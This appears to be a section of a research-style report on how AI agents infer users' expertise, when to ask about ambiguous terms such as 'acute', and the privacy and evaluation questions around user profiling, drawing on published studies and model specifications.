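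In principle, the agent can correct for the effect of its own writing style on the user's. Suppose experts use a technical term in 60% of their messages when the agent writes technically, but in only 20% when it writes plainly. For non-experts, the figures are 10% and 5%. The agent starts with a probability of 0.5 that the user is an expert, writes plainly and receives three messages without a technical term. If the messages are independent, each has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.84, and the probability of "expert" falls to 0.37. If the agent didn't account for its plain style and used the figures for technical writing, each ratio would be 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.44, and the probability would fall to 0.08.

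Wittwer and colleagues found that experts who were given a false rating of a layperson's knowledge didn't correct for it during the conversation. Their explanations were as technical at the end as at the beginning, although the conversations lasted about an hour and a half. The experts had few questions to learn from, since even overestimated laypeople asked fewer than four on average over six topics. The false rating also stayed on the screen throughout, and the experts may have trusted it more than what they read.

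A saved profile could have the same effect on an agent. Poole-Dayan and colleagues point to ChatGPT's memory feature, which stores personal details from one conversation for use in others. If an agent saves "not technical" after one plainly written exchange, it will start the next conversation with that estimate, and the user will have to correct a judgement they may never have seen.

### Privacy

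Inferring a person's profession can reveal something they chose not to mention. Suppose a nurse asks about her own cough and uses clinical shorthand out of habit, but doesn't mention her job. If the agent saves "probably a nurse on a respiratory ward" beside her question, it has linked her work to her health. Someone else with access to the account might recognise her from those two facts, especially if the times of her messages match a shift pattern. A wrong inference can also cause trouble, for example if someone reading the profile mistakes a patient for a member of staff.

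The agent could often store less information about the user. A note that she uses "acute" to mean recent onset would help it interpret the word next time more than a guess about her job would. The note still suggests medical training, but it doesn't reveal where she works. If the agent needs her profession for only one instruction, it can use the inference and then discard it.

Neplenbroek and colleagues argue that models should tell users when they infer someone's identity, and that users should control whether and how it affects the answers. They also tried to change the models' guesses by adjusting their internal activations. This was highly effective when they steered the models towards an identity that the user had stated. When the user had stated nothing, they tried to steer the models towards having no information about the user, but answers to indirect questions, such as requests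 for a story, then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. A setting that makes a model accept "I'm a statistician" may therefore be easier to build than one that stops it guessing.

Protecting privacy can also make it harder to find out whether an agent misreads some groups more often than others. A hospital can't compare how often its agent misreads experts who are native speakers and experts who aren't unless it knows which users belong to each group. It could ask volunteers for that information and keep it from the agent, but the volunteers might not be typical of the staff the agent misreads most.

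## When to act on a reading, state it or ask

A user can't correct an estimate of her expertise that she never sees, but if the agent asks which patients she wants first, she can tell it. Questions take time, though, and few people would keep using an assistant that asked about every ambiguous word. Whether the agent should ask depends on how likely it is to be wrong and how serious a mistake would be.

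Let $p$ be the probability that the agent's preferred reading is right, $C$ the cost of acting on a wrong reading and $Q$ the cost of asking. If the answer is sure to settle the matter, the agent should ask when

$$(1-p)\,C > Q$$

There was a 0.87 probability that the likely clinician whose spreadsheet had no severity score meant recent onset, so the chance of a wrong reading is 0.13. Answering a question might take this principal two minutes. If a colleague is going to phone the patients in the order the agent chooses, a wrong reading might waste 60 minutes. The expected loss is 0.13 × 60, or about 8 minutes, which is longer than answering would take, so the agent should ask. If the agent is only re-sorting a list on the screen, and the principal can undo a mistake in one minute, the expected loss is about 8 seconds, so the agent should just sort the list.

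Under this rule, the agent should act without asking once $p$ reaches $1 - Q/C$. In the 60-minute case, this threshold is 1 − 2/60, or about 0.97. Even if the agent were certain that the principal is a clinician, the probability of recent onset would be 0.96, so it would still be slightly better to ask. In the one-minute case, the agent should act whatever the value of $p$, because the question would take more time than the mistake would waste.

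An agent that is too sure of a person's expertise will skip questions it needs to ask. Suppose a mistake wastes 20 minutes, which puts the threshold for going ahead at 0.90. If the probability of recent onset is 0.87, the agent should ask. But an agent that wrongly treated the clinical vocabulary and the mention of a ward as independent would put that probability at 0.92 and go ahead. It would expect to misread 8 such people in 100 but would actually misread 13. It would also miss the answers that could have shown it was overconfident. Given how often models misjudge expertise, overconfidence is probably a more serious fault than asking a few unnecessary questions.

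The rule treats both mistakes as equally serious, but they may not be. Suppose sorting by onset loses 60 minutes if the principal meant severity, because the sickest patients wait, while the opposite mistake loses only 5. The expected loss is then 0.13 × 60, or 7.8 minutes, for sorting by onset and 0.87 × 5, or about 4.4 minutes, for sorting by severity. Asking still loses less time than either. But if the agent can't reach the principal, it should sort by severity, even though the principal probably meant onset.

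### Four ways to respond

The agent can first sort the list both ways and compare the results. If the same patients come out on top, the ambiguity makes no difference and the agent doesn't need to ask.

If the orders differ, the agent can act silently, act and state its reading, produce a result that serves both senses, or ask first. The comparison depends largely on whether the principal would notice a mistake. In the one-minute case, suppose a principal who notices the wrong order loses one minute, and one who doesn't notice loses 60. Suppose also that principals miss a silent mistake one time in four, but only one time in twenty if a note explains how the agent sorted the list. The costs in minutes are then:

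| Response | Principal's time | Expected cost of a misreading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act silently | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Act and state the reading | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Serve both senses | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ask first | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |

Uncaught mistakes make acting silently as bad as asking. A one-line note would let the principal catch most of them, provided it describes what the agent did. For example, a principal who wanted the sickest patients first would notice the mistake from "Sorted by date of onset, newest first", but not from "Acute cases first", which fits either meaning.

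Serving both senses works out slightly better than the note in this example, but it isn't always practical. This spreadsheet has no severity score, so the agent would have to judge severity from the written notes and might get it wrong. The number of versions also grows quickly, since three terms with two senses each give eight combinations. For the charity manager who asked about a "significant" rise in donations, two short lists would work well: the months with the largest rises, and the months whose rises are unlikely to be due to chance.

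A note is little use after an action that nobody can undo. If the agent has already sent letters to the wrong patients, the principal can only learn from the note what went wrong, so the agent should ask before sending any. If the principal has gone home, asking may delay the letters by a night instead of two minutes, but the agent can draft both sets in the meantime and leave them unsent.

Language models have tended to act too soon. Gallaba and colleagues cite a study by Wu and Fard in which models wrote code instead of asking a question for more than 60% of the programming problems that needed clarification. Their own system, AlignMind, uses several agents to interview users at length about software. It made 10.6 times as many model calls as a single prompted model and used 30 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes). One question about one word would take far less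 computation. These figures also leave out the user's time, which usually matters more than the computation when the question is short.

### Asking about the term instead of the person

"Are you a doctor?" sounds like a natural question for an agent that is unsure of someone's expertise. A question about the term is much better evidence. The table shows 1,000 principals like the one in the 0.87 example, using the same invented sense priors:

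| | Mean recent onset | Mean severe |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 789 | 29 |
| Everyone else | 78 | 104 |

(The share of clinicians is higher than 0.69 because the missing severity column makes recent onset more likely, and clinicians mean that more often.)

An agent that sorts by onset for everybody misreads 133 of these 1,000 people. If it asks whether they are clinicians, then sorts by onset for clinicians and by severity for everyone else, it still misreads 29 clinicians and 78 others, 107 people in all. The question prevents only 26 mistakes. At 60 minutes a mistake, it saves an average of 1.6 minutes per person but takes 2, so it isn't worth asking. Asking "Do you want the most recent cases first, or the most severe?" could prevent all 133 mistakes and save an average of 8 minutes per person.

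Asking what a person means by a term also avoids requesting personal information, and nobody has a reason to lie in reply. It works even for people who use the term differently from most of their profession, such as a nurse who says "acute" to mean severe.

When it asks, the agent should describe the possible results in plain words, or show one: "This puts yesterday's mild itch above nine years of severe back pain. Is that what you want?" Asking "Do you mean acute in the clinical sense?" is useless if the person doesn't know the word has a clinical sense. The question should also leave room for an answer the agent didn't suggest, since a hospital manager may use "acute" to mean everyone in the short-term beds. Even if people gave an unhelpful answer such as "whatever you think" a third of the time, asking would save more than 5 minutes on average.

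Asking about the person's job can help when a long task contains many specialist terms, because the answer is relevant to all of them. The agent should still ask directly about any term that affects a step requiring a lot of time or money.

### Remembering what a person means by a term

Once the principal has answered, the agent should store what this person means by the term, without adding a guess about their profession such as "probably a clinician". A useful record would contain the term "acute", the meaning "began recently", the task (sorting a patient list), the date, and whether the principal stated the meaning or merely didn't object to it.

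A record kept outside the conversation remains available when parts of the conversation are cut. OpenAI (2025) explains in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, that ChatGPT cuts parts of conversations that grow too long for the model to process. The user may not know which parts the model can still use. If a principal defines "acute" in the morning and that definition is cut, the principal could get a different sort order in the afternoon.

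How far the agent should generalise a stored meaning depends on how similar the next case is. If the same person asks for the acute cases on next week's list, the stored meaning of "acute" should nearly always apply. The agent can also infer something about "chronic", since someone who uses "acute" for a recent condition probably uses "chronic" for a long-lasting one. It can infer almost nothing about what that person means by "significant". The stored meaning may not even apply to "acute" in another kind of task, such as a report on hospital beds. It applies only to that person, so the agent should start afresh if a colleague uses the same login.

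A stored answer makes most repeat questions unnecessary. Suppose it raises the probability that the principal means recent onset to 0.98. If a mistake would waste 60 minutes, the expected loss is 1.2 minutes, so the agent shouldn't ask again. But if a mistake would waste three hours, the expected loss is 3.6 minutes and a quick check is worthwhile.

The agent should also reconsider a stored meaning when something conflicts with it. The principal might write "my acute back pain is in its ninth year", pass on an instruction from someone else, or ask for something that makes no sense with that meaning. If she explains that "acute" refers to short-term beds in the budget, the agent should add that sense for budget work and keep the old one for patient lists, which it would otherwise misread.

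### Letting users change the estimate

*Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* tested an assistant that adapted to people's expertise without letting them adjust it. Sixteen users of the customer-data platform each attempted two sets of eight certification questions, with ten minutes per set. They used the ordinary assistant for one set and the personalised assistant for the other, in an order decided by coin toss. The personalised assistant gave novices longer, plainer answers with step-by-step directions, and gave experts shorter answers with more jargon. It based each person's level on their job role and didn't revise it during the test.

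Three experts never used either assistant, which left 13 people. On questions where participants used the assistant, these were the average scores:

| | Ordinary assistant | Personalised assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Five novices | 49.2% | 56.0% |
| Four intermediates | 56.3% | 51.3% |
| Four experts | 68.3% | 74.2% |

These differences are small enough that one or two answers could account for any of them. One answer changes a person's score by at least 12.5 points and a group's average by at least 2.5.

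Participants found the personalised assistant slightly more helpful than the ordinary one, but harder to understand and more frustrating. The experts thought it matched their level better, while the others thought the ordinary assistant did. The researchers suspected that its long answers burdened novices under time pressure. They later showed four of the novices pairs of answers to their own questions, without a time limit, and the novices preferred the personalised answers between 79% and 86% of the time. Their expertise had hardly changed, but their needs had, and an agent couldn't have inferred that from their job roles.

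Estimating expertise during the test might have made things worse. Novices often copied the exam questions almost word for word, although the researchers had asked participants not to. As a result, novices' queries averaged 20.1 words and 1.97 specialist terms, compared with 10.8 and 1.22 for experts. A language model also rated the novices' queries as more expert. An assistant that relied on those signals could have given novices the short, technical answers meant for experts. The researchers recommend combining automatic personalisation with controls that users can set.

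Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, had already built controls of this kind. They trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. A panel beside the chat showed the most likely value of each attribute, with the model's confidence as a percentage. If a user changed a value, the system altered the activations to match and wrote a new answer.

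Nineteen people used the system to get advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the panel was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time. Across all turns, it was right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). Participants rated their desire to see the panel 6.11 out of 7, although five said it made them uncomfortable. One participant had asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives. When he set his socioeconomic status to "low", the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days.

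The Maldives trip shows the trouble with correcting a term's meaning by editing a profile of the person. Someone who sees "clinician: 69%" can't tell how it will affect her patient list, and changing it could alter answers that have nothing to do with "acute". A panel showing "acute: began recently" would let her see how the agent had interpreted the term and change only that. Nobody in the study tried such a panel. Chen and colleagues didn't include expertise among the attributes, and most of their participants had a background in science or technology.

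### Published guidance from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's guidance on ambiguous requests is close to the decision rule. If a user's intent is unclear, OpenAI wants the model to give "a robust answer or a safe guess if it can", state its assumptions and ask questions as appropriate. A robust answer could be a result that works for both senses of the term, and the sorted list with a note is a guess with stated assumptions. OpenAI adds that an agent should minimise the "expected irreversible costs" of a misunderstanding, which is the left side of the rule, counting only harm that can't be undone.

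The same document discourages needless questions. OpenAI warns that constant requests for confirmation could teach users to approve everything automatically. If so, trivial questions make important ones less effective. One of its examples avoids the problem by making the action safer. When a user asks the model to delete old promotional emails, the model offers to archive them instead, so the user can recover any it shouldn't have removed.

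OpenAI tells models to consider contextual cues and the user's history when they interpret an instruction. It also tells them to assume by default that users have the goals and preferences of an average, reasonable person, but this default doesn't specify what users mean by a word.

This wording dates from October 2025. OpenAI revised the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The summaries of those changes cover teenage users, false premises and a new section on capabilities and limits, but not the rules on ambiguous instructions. Both revisions also included smaller edits.

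Written guidance states what a developer intends. Anthropic says its constitution, published in January 2026, is crucial to Claude's training and directly shapes the model's behaviour. OpenAI trains its models on the principles in the Model Spec, but acknowledges that the models don't yet fully reflect them. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured the gap with 596 short conversations, each testing one clause of the Model Spec. GPT-4o complied in 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. The conversations don't yet cover agents, so these scores don't measure how well a model decides whether to ask before it sorts a list or sends a letter.

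### A test that varies only the expertise cues

Researchers could test that decision by changing only the expertise cues and keeping the patient list and the instruction the same. The principal might state a profession, use a clinical abbreviation, paste in a referral letter or give no cue.

A program can easily score the chosen sense by checking whether the itch or the back pain comes first. Deciding which order is correct takes more work. Researchers could show both orders to clinicians and lay people and ask which one they would mean by the instruction.

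Scoring only whether the agent chose the right sense would reward an agent that asks every time, so the test should also vary the consequences of a mistake. In one version the agent would only display the list, and in another it would send the list to a colleague who rings the patients. Using the invented figures, the researchers could count each question as 2 minutes lost, and each misreading as 1 minute lost in the first version and 60 in the second. An agent that always asked would lose an average of 2 minutes per instruction in both versions. One that never asked and misread 13% of instructions would lose an average of about 8 seconds in the first version and 8 minutes in the second. An agent that followed the decision rule would get the better score in each version.

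Guo and Wolfe offer a useful model for scoring whether a question was appropriate. They wrote a short rubric for each conversation and checked each rubric against sample responses that people had labelled as compliant or not.

The test should also compare groups with the same expertise. For example, two nurses could give the same job title and instruction, one in idiomatic English and the other with small errors typical of a second language. Researchers would need to compare how often the agent asks each nurse a question and how often it misreads her. An agent could misread both groups equally often and still take more of one group's time. If it questioned 40% of the non-native speakers and 10% of the native speakers, the non-native speakers would lose an average of 48 seconds each and the native speakers 12.

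Researchers would need about 290 conversations per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 80% and 70% correct at the usual 5% significance level. Those conversations should use many different terms and introductions, because 290 runs of a single prompt would show only how the agent handles that prompt.
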